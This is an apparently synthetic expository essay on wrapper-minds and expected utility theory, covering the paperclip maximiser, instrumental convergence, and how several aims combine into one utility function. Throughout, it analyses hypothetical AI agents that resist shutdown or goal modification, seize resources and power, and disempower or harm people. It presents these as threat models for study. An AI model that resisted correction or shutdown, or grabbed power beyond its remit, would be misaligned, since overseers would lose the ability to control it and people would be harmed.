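# Wrapper-minds with complex goals: why an agent with many values can still damage what its goal leaves out

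## What a wrapper-mind is and what a utility function does

A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal, which its own thinking cannot change. The idea is part of the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which asks what a machine far more capable than any human would do with whatever goal it had. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent with many aims, or subtle ones, can also damage things that carry no weight in its goal, and what happens to those things matters most to anyone living near it. The paperclip example can obscure this because its goal is so simple that people may blame the simplicity for the danger, which confuses several different facts about goals.

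### Where the idea comes from

The starting point is nostalgebraist's *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), a post by a pseudonymous blogger on LessWrong, an online forum for writing on rationality and AI. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. nostalgebraist had noticed that people who wrote about the dangers of AGI kept taking the same bundle of assumptions for granted:

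1. The AGI has a single terminal goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake and not as a means.
2. The goal is a fixed part of the machine. Left to itself, the AGI will never modify it.
3. The outermost loop of the AGI's thinking is a search for whatever best serves the goal, or at least the AGI behaves as though this were so.
4. That loop settles which of the AGI's abilities to use, when, and how.
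5. Control runs one way only. Nothing the AGI learns or works out in the course of using its abilities can alter the goal.

An AGI's abilities still produce most of its behaviour. An AGI that plays chess well does so because of some internal routine for winning chess games, and the goal "maximise paperclips" doesn't help it choose a move. The AGI uses its terminal goal one level up, to decide whether playing chess is worthwhile. The goal is called a wrapper because it is a layer of purpose around a large body of skill.

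nostalgebraist wanted to know why anyone should believe all this, above all the part about the goal never changing. Humans outstripped the other apes without any such structure. Their goals shift over a lifetime, and they often welcome the shift. (Whether the training of AI systems tends to produce wrapper-minds all the same is a dispute of its own.)

According to a standard argument, a wrapper-mind will stay one once it exists. A respondent to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* illustrated this with a story about Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would turn him into a homicidal maniac. He refuses because he does not want people to die and can see that he would kill them after taking it. Similarly, any agent that judges its options by a fixed goal would use that goal to decide whether to adopt a different one, and the change would nearly always look like a loss. nostalgebraist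 had already accepted this argument, which explains why a wrapper-mind would guard its goal but doesn't explain why a mind would be a wrapper-mind in the first place.

The term "wrapper-mind" comes from the follow-up, nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). The author calls the piece more poetic than argumentative, and much of it is (wrapper-minds are "nightmares" and "world-enders"), but it also contains a two-part argument.

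A powerful optimiser with nothing to check it will pick the outcomes that score highest on its exact goal, and those outcomes tend to be extreme. Two standards that agree about ordinary outcomes can disagree sharply about extreme ones, so the best outcome by the optimiser's standard will probably be very bad by almost any other. So nostalgebraist concludes that sharing most of a wrapper-mind's preferences is not enough to be safe from it, because it will ruin whatever falls outside the shared ones. Sharing all of them exactly would mean landing in "a set of measure zero", a mathematical term for a set that a random pick has zero probability of hitting. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that if the good goals seem to have measure zero, perhaps one should choose a better measure; nobody proposes to pick an AI's goal at random. Another commenter, andrew sauer, answered that nobody knows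 how to construct such a measure, and that this is the problem.

The other part concerns growth. A person might love spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and at thirty the theory of spin glasses, a topic in physics that the child could not have named. Nobody planned this, and the thirty-year-old does not regret it. A wrapper-mind would use the powers of the thirty-year-old, and later of something thirty million years old, to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It could come to understand that the idea was confused, but it would keep the same goal. Nobody could argue it out of that goal, as one person can sometimes argue another out of a moral view.

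A wrapper-mind is a general problem-solver attached to a static value function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes that stays the same while everything else about the agent improves. The definition doesn't restrict what the rule can score.

### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where the numbers come from with a choice of holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. To place Bangkok, offer the traveller a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the odds until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Then Bangkok belongs three quarters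 of the way up the scale:

u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities with each one weighted by its probability. In general, for a gamble L with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the option for which this sum is highest. The traveller will give up Bangkok for a lottery with an 80% chance of Cardiff, since 0.8 is more than 0.75, but she will keep Bangkok if the chance is only 70%. The scale is a convention. Numbering the three cities 1, 4 and 5 would describe her equally well, so a utility of zero has no special meaning, and only the relative gaps between outcomes affect her choices.

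Suppose the traveller's utility for each city is the same whether her neighbour's garden lives or dies. The garden is then outside her goal. If she must choose between a 75% chance of Cardiff with the garden alive and a 75.01% chance of Cardiff with the garden dead (she gets Amsterdam otherwise), she takes the second. She bears the garden no ill will, but the second option gives her a slightly higher chance of Cardiff, and the garden doesn't affect her expected utility. A real traveller would hesitate, but only because her utility function includes the garden.

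### What the theorem requires of a goal

The usual reason given for expecting an agent to behave like this is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
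- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle might pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, only poorer.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people reject that when the terrible outcome is their own death, and then cross a busy street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
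- Independence: where two gambles offer the same thing with the same probability, the agent ignores that part and compares only what differs.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires all of them, but this does not affect what the theorem permits.

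It also permits any goal. abramdemski's *VNM Theorem* begins with "some set of outcomes" and builds gambles from them. No condition limits what the outcomes are or which numbers are assigned to them. An agent that ranks gambles by expected value meets all four of the theorem's conditions, whatever number each outcome has. Its preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers. They satisfy continuity because a weighted average of a low number and a high one can equal any value in between. They satisfy independence because mixing the same third prize, in the same proportion, into two gambles adds the same amount to both.

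So the table can be arbitrarily complex. If twenty yes-or-no features describe an outcome, there are 2²⁰ possible outcomes, a little over a million, and each could have its own number, with no pattern that anyone could summarise. An agent with that table satisfies the axioms just as fully as one whose utility is the number of paperclips.

The theorem is also weaker than people sometimes think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can either take utilities as basic and derive what the agent ought to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did the latter, and their result does not require the agent to store a number or a goal. The theorem also describes an agent's preferences only at one time. An agent could satisfy all four axioms on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday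 with a different one. To get from the theorem to a wrapper-mind, one has to add the premise that the utility function does not change.

### Four properties of a goal

Much discussion of wrapper-minds mixes up four things that vary separately: how complex the goal is, how many aims it has, whether it can change, and how hard the agent pursues it.

A goal is complex if an exact description of it has to be long, however many aims it includes. An agent that wants only to make copies of one particular cathedral, correct to the last scratch on the stone, has a single aim that would take volumes to write down, while an agent that wants paperclips and staples has two aims that fit in half a line. An agent with several aims can still have a single goal in the sense that matters here, since one utility function can score many things at once. A respondent to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed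 goals?* imagined a woman, Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. Alice and the werewolf could spend their time undoing each other's work, but they would both do better to agree on a compromise between their two utility functions and become one agent that pursues it from then on. That agent would be a wrapper-mind with a goal in two parts.

The word "wrapper" refers to whether a mind's goal can change, but a changeable goal is less reassuring than it sounds. Donald Hobson, commenting on nostalgebraist's second post, described a paperclip maximiser that will switch to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal can change in response to what it observes, but that makes it no safer. Hobson argued that the great majority of changeable goals are like this one, and that only a tiny fraction change the way a thoughtful person's do, in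 response to evidence and moral argument.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp either. Another commenter, Darcey, asked about a paperclip maximiser that has no built-in definition of a paperclip and has to learn from people what they mean by the word. It might learn that paperclips are for holding paper together and conclude that it needs to keep both paper and humans around. This agent is probably still a wrapper-mind on the definition above, because the instruction to maximise whatever people mean by "paperclip" stays the same and only the agent's beliefs about what satisfies it change. Darcey still thought it was a terrible design, because people could redirect the machine by calling something else a paperclip.

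The last property is how hard the agent pursues its goal, which the axioms leave completely open. The traveller with three brochures on her table can be a flawless expected utility maximiser by picking the best of the three. A superintelligence with her utility function might look through billions of plans, including plans to buy the airline or rebuild Cardiff. Both maximise expected utility over the options they consider, but they differ in how far they search and what means they can use. Hard optimisation means searching extremely widely with extremely powerful means.

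### How the readers of the post divided

Separating these properties makes the comments on nostalgebraist's second post easier to follow, because several of the people who seem to disagree are talking about different properties.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, returned to the post in about late 2024 and compared wrapper-minds to the tyrannical soul in Plato's *Republic*, in which one desire rules all the others. But he thought Plato would have stressed that there is a single ruling desire, whereas for a wrapper-mind it hardly matters whether the goal is "just paperclips vs. some complicated mix of lots of different things". The emphasis is instead on the goal being immutable, and in particular on it not responding to reasoned discussion. This fits a footnote to the earlier post, where nostalgebraist explains that the argument depends only on whether an AGI must have fixed preferences,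 not on whether they must be consistent. Still, it is understandable that readers might think the goal has to be simple, since the first item on nostalgebraist's list is a *single* terminal goal.

Immutability is only part of the case that wrapper-minds are dangerous. It accounts for the spaceship half of nostalgebraist's argument, in which a mistaken goal stays mistaken for ever. The half about extremes depends on how hard the agent optimises and on a mismatch between its goal and other people's. An agent that pursued a fixed goal feebly would be a nuisance at worst, while one whose goal changed every century could still do a great deal of harm before the first change.

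Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, thought that nostalgebraist's contrast between human values and a wrapper-mind's goal would fail to persuade many readers. On what Nesov called the standard position, the complexity of human values belongs to the goal that humans would arrive at after long reflection, and an agent with that goal is just "a paperclipper whose goals are much more detailed". On this view, the complexity of human values cannot show that humans are a different kind of agent. Nesov was reporting this position more than defending it. When another commenter, TurnTrout, pointed out that human values vary with time and context, Nesov agreed that people as they are do not have wrapper-mind values, so both based the difference on something other than complexity. Nesov said he expected that it would still be wise for people to build wrapper-minds eventually, to manage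 the universe on their behalf.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, suggested that people blame expected utility maximisation for how badly a paperclip maximiser or a happiness maximiser would behave, when the fault lies with the narrow utility functions in those examples. He pictured expected utility maximisation on behalf of humans as a settlement negotiated among all of a person's diverse values, rather than one thin idea of what people "really" want. He is right that the mathematics does not impose a narrow goal. But his settlement is attractive because the values in it are human ones. The same negotiation among a thousand other aims, none of them concerned with people, would produce an equally intricate utility function that satisfies the four axioms just as well but leaves people out, as the neighbour's garden was left out.

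## The paperclip maximiser: one simple aim

The paperclip maximiser has about the simplest goal a wrapper-mind could have, so it is a good case for checking whether a goal's simplicity contributes to the damage the agent does.

### Two authors and two lessons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both used the example in public in 2003, and it is unclear who thought of it first. On 11 March, in a post to the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing a machine devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented a paper containing the example at a conference that summer, and must have written it some time earlier. Yudkowsky remembers an older post with the example, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so.

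Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses the paperclip example twice. He first uses it to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be completely arbitrary, such as making paperclips, and it could resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how such a machine might come about. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in its goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. His next sentence describes a subtler failure, in which the superintelligence creates a world that people might now judge desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", where things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. The paper therefore also warns about more attractive goals, though this warning is much less famous than the paperclip example.

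Bostrom also saw the stability that frightened nostalgebraist as a reason to build a superintelligence with a single explicit top goal. He wrote that humans have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, but a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal would keep it, so a friendly machine would stay friendly.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI that people had given some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. In 2018 he described a utility function that seems "randomly-rolled" to us, and that happens to get its highest score per gram from tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. The entry now calls the agent a "squiggle maximiser". Even if its utility function had a million arbitrary entries, the agent would fill the universe with copies of whatever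 scored best for a given amount of matter, provided that thing was small and could be copied. Anyone who saw only the result would wrongly conclude that the goal had been simple.

The same entry gives two reasons for using paperclips as the example. Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, seems harmless and stirs little emotion.

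### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the agent an exact utility function. It is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If the paperclips last t₁, t₂, t₃ seconds and so on, then

U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

A paperclip that lasts a thousand years counts for as much as a thousand that last one year each, so the agent has a reason to guard its paperclips as well as make them. The argument that this ends badly for people has six premises:

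1. The aim has no upper limit. The trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first, and the agent never has enough.
2. Matter and energy are useful for the aim. Paperclips need metal, and mining, transport and guarding need power.
3. People and ecosystems hold matter and energy, both in their bodies and in the land, water and sunlight they live on.
4. Their loss costs the agent nothing, because U has no term for them.
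5. People might interfere. They could switch the machine off or try to change its goal. Jeff Rose, commenting on nostalgebraist's second post, added that they might build a rival AGI.
6. The agent is powerful enough to act on all this. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, and able to bring about almost any outcome.

A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for a handful of paperclips. The agent would start with richer ore, but its utility function counts only paperclips, so it would take the iron from human bodies once doing so increased the total. Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Most people would probably be dead long before the agent turned to their bodies. An older version of the LessWrong Wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* describes human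 extinction as a side effect of the optimiser consuming resources that people need to survive.

None of the six premises is about simplicity. Three of them concern the goal: it has no upper limit, matter helps achieve it, and it leaves people out. All six would also hold for an agent with the complex goal of making as many exact copies as possible of one cathedral.

A simple goal that leaves people out doesn't always give a machine reason to gather resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. This goal is about as simple as making paperclips and leaves people out just as completely, but stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would only delay the milk. Simplicity does make the omission easy to see. Anyone can check that people are missing from "maximise paperclips", but nobody could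 check a goal with a million entries by reading through it.

### From paperclips to almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would seek the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify theirs. His example was a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarised the case for self-protection by saying that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot also seeks computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

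Bostrom gave the claim its standard wording in 2012. He argued that certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping the same goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The wording does not quite fit the paperclip maximiser, since an aim without an upper limit is never realised. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. An obvious candidate for an expected utility maximiser is that a means promotes the goal if it raises expected utility.

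It is harder to show that agents are likely to pursue whatever would be useful to them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time that he values more and he would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he also has plenty of uses for money, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others for one.

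These considerations give a paperclip maximiser little reason for restraint. It has no other goals to sacrifice, so it gives up only the paperclips it could have made while gathering power. Thorstad's reply shouldn't reassure anyone about agents with several goals either. He stays out of the bank because of what his other goals are, and a man who wanted money, fast cars and a large stamp collection would have no such scruples. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that nation-states can seek power without obliterating every competitor. They explain this by saying that a state can want power and still care a little about how foreigners fare.

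Thorstad also objects that anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that agents will want power to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that they will want some power is not enough. A paperclip maximiser meets this condition because its aim has no upper limit and gives people no weight, but showing that agents in general meet it requires a separate argument.

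### Goals drawn at random

Gallow and Tarsney (2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*) both ask what we could predict about a rational agent while knowing nothing about its goals. Both represent this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, but they reach rather different conclusions.

Gallow gives every possible world a random number for how much his imagined superintelligence, Sia, wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below. In a one-off choice between any two options, such as seizing the world's power stations or learning the Macarena, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

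Biases do appear when she has three or more options, or a series of choices. To derive one of them, Gallow assumes that the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages many random numbers, so it usually lands near the middle. An act with one certain result can land anywhere, and more often comes top (or bottom). The spread is proportional to

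‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities that the act gives to each world. This is 1 for a certain result and 1/2 for an even chance of four. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be small: in Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

She also leans towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose five prizes come up on five successive days, and taking one ends the game. Today's prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits. For a similar reason she tends to preserve her desires. If changing them would commit her to prize a, while keeping them would let her pick between a and b, then keeping them offers two possible endings and changing them offers one. With all three endings scored from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. (Southan,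 Ward and Semler dispute even this item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, their 2025 paper, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. A bias towards having further choices can even work against survival. If a safe option leads to no further choices, while Russian roulette gives survivors another one, a random Sia may well choose roulette. There are many plans for seizing power, which favours them, but they also leave a lot to chance, which counts against them. Gallow wrote in an online comment that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He concludes that Bostrom's thesis is mostly false, and that the little truth in it gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

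Tarsney defines power in terms of positions in a decision tree, each of which gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. One position confers more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and it chooses that position with probability 1 if the set of lotteries expands in every direction. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can always do nothing and get whatever lottery its death would have produced.

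Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other nine with probability 1/9. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. A paperclip maximiser is more like the agent that values only one outcome, because almost every possible future has a tiny fraction of the paperclips in the best one.

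This difficulty mostly disappears near the top of the scale. Whatever an agent's utility function, nothing is better for it than the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The argument supports a much weaker conclusion if future AI agents have to live among many others of comparable strength. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. But if an agent wants the iron in people's bodies, its power to take that iron does come at their expense.

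The two papers differ largely over what a goal can be about. Sia's desires cover whole worlds, including what she did in them, so she might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of the digits of π to conquer anyone. If every world includes the choice that led to it, no two acts can share an outcome, so no position can offer all the outcomes that another does and more. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares about final outcomes, regardless of how it reached them. The paperclip maximiser fits this model because it values two histories equally if they have the same total of paperclip-seconds, whatever it did in them.

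The two papers weaken the generalisation from paperclips to almost any goal, but not the argument about paperclips. We know the paperclip maximiser's goal, so we can work out directly that matter would help achieve it. Generalising is sound for aims that always benefit from more resources, and fairly sound for agents close to absolute power, but otherwise it depends on the details. The goal need not be simple in either case. A randomly drawn goal is about as complex as a goal can be, and most agents with such a goal would want near-absolute power.

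### A maximiser that learns what paperclips are for

Darcey's paperclip maximiser learns the word "paperclip" from people and may decide that it needs them. It might even respond to what they want. Darcey suggested that if people started clipping more sheets together, the machine might notice and make bigger paperclips. This changes the premise that the agent can lose people without any harm to its goal, though how much depends on what the machine takes "paperclip" to mean.

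Suppose a bent wire counts as a paperclip as long as somebody exists who could use it. One small office would make any number of paperclips count, and the goal would again leave out the other eight billion people. Suppose instead that every paperclip has to be holding real paper for a real person. The machine would need a great many people, all clipping as much paper as possible, and it would house and feed them with as few resources as it could without slowing them down. A farmer who cares only about eggs needs hens, but may keep them in very small cages. Under either definition, pain, boredom and the loss of freedom lower the machine's utility only if they interfere with the clipping.

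People would not be safe as teachers either, because the machine could exploit the same loophole that Darcey expected people to use. If a paperclip is whatever people call one at the time, the easiest way to make a great many is to persuade or force people to call grains of sand paperclips. The designers could prevent this by fixing the word's meaning when they switched the machine on. The machine would then no longer need anyone's opinion, and whether it needed people at all would depend on that fixed meaning.

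## An agent with several aims: how they combine into one utility function

The paperclip maximiser never has to weigh one aim against another. An agent that also wanted staples would have to, because the same steel can't become both. Having two aims doesn't necessarily make the agent pursue each one less hard, or make the aims limit each other. An agent with several aims can optimise hard as long as they combine into a single ranking of whole outcomes, or something close to one. For example, an agent that scores three points for each paperclip and two for each staple has a single total to raise, and it can search for ways to raise it as widely as a paperclip maximiser would.

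### Ninety units and three aims

Suppose an agent has 90 units of resources and three aims, A, B and C, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Each unit of resources buys one unit of progress on whichever aim the agent spends it on. Write a, b and c for the amounts that go to the three aims. The simplest formula is a weighted sum of the amounts:

U = 3a + 2b + c

Each unit of resources adds 3 to the agent's score if spent on A, 2 if spent on B, and 1 if spent on C. These rates stay the same however much the agent has already spent, so it spends all 90 units on A and scores 270. It still cares about B and C. If each unit of resources produced two units of B instead of one, spending on B would add 4 per unit, and the agent would switch its whole budget to B. But anyone watching it in the original situation would think it had only one aim.

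Another formula builds in diminishing returns:

U = 3 ln a + 2 ln b + ln c

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so one more unit of A now adds about 3/a, which shrinks as the agent gets more A. In the best split, a further unit would add the same amount wherever it went, so 3/a = 2/b = 1/c. This makes a three times c and b twice c. Since the three add up to 90, a is 45, b is 30 and c is 15. Moving one unit from A to C would lose about 0.067 of utility and gain about 0.065, a slight net loss.

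An agent could also drop the weights and score each outcome by its worst-served aim:

U = the smallest of a, b and c

Anything above the smallest amount then adds nothing, so the agent gives 30 units to each aim.

| Formula | A | B | C | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of amounts | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Smallest amount | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

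The shape of the function determines how the units are divided among the aims, but the agent uses all 90 in every case. A ninety-first unit would raise U by 3 with the weighted sum, by about 1/15 with the logarithms, and by 1/3 when U is the smallest amount, because each aim would get a third of the unit. All three agents would take the extra unit, and none would use any of it on D, a fourth thing their formulas leave out.

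The shape does affect how much risk an agent will run to get more. Suppose each agent is offered a coin toss that either doubles its 90 units or halves them. The agent with the weighted sum would accept, because its expected utility rises from 270 to (540 + 135)/2 = 337.5. So would the agent with the smallest amount, whose expected utility rises from 30 to 37.5. For the agent with logarithms, doubling adds 6 ln 2 and halving subtracts the same amount, so it is indifferent, and at slightly worse odds it would refuse. Its caution would protect a neighbour whose resources were dangerous to seize, but only while seizing them remained dangerous.

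### Pareto optimality and weighted sums

An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Splitting the 90 units 30/30/20 is not Pareto optimal, because the ten idle units could go to C without taking any from A or B. Every split that uses all 90 is Pareto optimal, from 90/0/0 to 30/30/30. An agent that always counts more of any aim as an improvement, and searches hard enough, will end up with a Pareto-optimal option whatever its formula, because with any other option it could still gain on one aim without losing on another.

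A theorem connects this idea to weighted sums. If the achievable combinations form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal combination maximises some weighted sum of the aims. A set is convex if it includes every mixture on the straight line between any two of its members.

A graph shows why this holds for two aims. Suppose we plot every achievable combination of paperclips (across) and staples (up), and pick a Pareto-optimal point P. No achievable point lies in the region above and to the right of P, since it would be better on both counts. That region and the achievable region are both convex, and a straight line can always be drawn between two convex regions that don't overlap. This line passes through P, and its slope gives a rate of exchange between paperclips and staples. If we use that rate to set the weights, no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than P. The weights can't be negative,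 because the whole upper-right region lies on one side of the line. Conversely, if all the weights are positive, whatever maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because getting more of one item without less of the other would raise the sum.

Without convexity, a Pareto optimal option may not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose an agent has only three options: ten paperclips, ten staples, or four of each. Four of each is Pareto optimal, but if the weights are w and 1 − w, it scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. If the agent can randomize among the options with any probabilities, and cares only about expected amounts, the set of expected amounts is convex. But a fair coin toss between ten paperclips and ten staples then gives an expected five of each, so four of each is no longer Pareto optimal.

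The theorem gives weights for one choice at a time, and they may change from one choice to the next. The agent that maximises the smallest amount picks 30/30/30. With equal weights, that is a best choice, but so is every other split of the 90 units, because all the splits have the same total. If progress on A took twice as many units, the agent would pick an amount of 22.5 for each aim. That choice maximises a weighted sum only if A has twice the weight of B or C. A's weight is higher because progress on A takes more units, not because the agent cares more about A.

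### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which the same weights must apply to every choice. He considered a society whose members all maximise expected utility, and a planner who does the same on society's behalf. The planner must rank one gamble above another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The theorem also covers a single agent that combines several aims, with each aim, like each member of the society, having its own utility function.

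In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove a small version with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth m to Ann, and a strawberry is worth n to Bob. On the planner's scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. Let x be the planner's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

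Now compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same even chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so unanimity makes the tosses equally good. The together toss is worth x/2 to the planner. To value the apart toss, note that when Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's utility matters, so the planner must score Ann's apple at m times w, where w is the score for a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning Bob's strawberry scores n times v, where v is the score for a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. Therefore

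x/2 = (w·m)/2 + (v·n)/2, and so x = w·m + v·n

The weights w and v don't depend on which fruit is on offer. But the proof doesn't determine how large they are, so a planner who valued Ann a million times as much as Bob would also satisfy its conditions.

The logarithmic formula for the 90 units has Harsanyi's form, a weighted sum of three utility functions, but the smallest-amount formula does not. Suppose each aim's utility is the amount it receives, and an agent using the smallest-amount formula must choose between 20 units for each aim and a lottery that gives all 90 units to one aim picked at random. The lottery gives each aim 30 units on average, so it is better for every aim. But the agent chooses the 20 units each, because the lottery is certain to leave two aims with nothing. This choice violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition. The agent still maximises the expected value of a utility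 function, so a goal can combine several aims into one number without being a weighted sum of their utilities.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to AI. CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. According to the post, designers should accept a weighted sum, because an AI with any other formula might choose an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. One commenter replied that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises, and another gave an example that makes this tempting. Two agents are fighting over the universe, and each has a 30% chance of winning. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other wants the same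 for staples. A merged agent that left neither of them worse off would have to prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to getting either for certain. No expected utility maximiser can have that preference, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its prizes and so can't be higher than both.

The commenters discussed Yudkowsky's proposed solution, which is to toss the coin first and then build whichever maximiser wins. This raises each side's chance from 30% to 50%. The compromise produces an agent with just one aim, and at least 90% of the universe becomes stationery either way.

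Harsanyi's theorem also fails when the members of a society have different beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, trace this result to the economist Philippe Mongin, who attributed it to "spurious unanimity". Suppose Ann is sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is sure that it won't. They would both welcome a bet that gives everything to Ann if it rains and to Bob if it doesn't, but they agree only because they disagree about the weather, so their agreement gives the planner little reason to approve. Pivato and Tchouante recover the weighted sum by counting unanimity only for events whose probabilities nearly everyone would agree on, such as the value of a distant digit in the decimal expansion of an unknown quantity. A single mind is usually an easier case, because the same beliefs can inform all its aims.

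### Strict priority

Some agents have several aims that no single utility function can represent. Suppose an agent gives A strict priority over B, so it compares options by A and looks at B only to break ties. We can try to score its options as the traveller scored Bangkok. Getting both A and B is best, getting A alone comes next, and getting neither is worst. To place A alone on the scale, we need a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as A alone. But any gamble with even a tiny chance of the worst outcome gives a smaller chance of A, so the agent prefers A alone. It therefore violates the continuity axiom, and we need two numbers to describe how much it likes an outcome.

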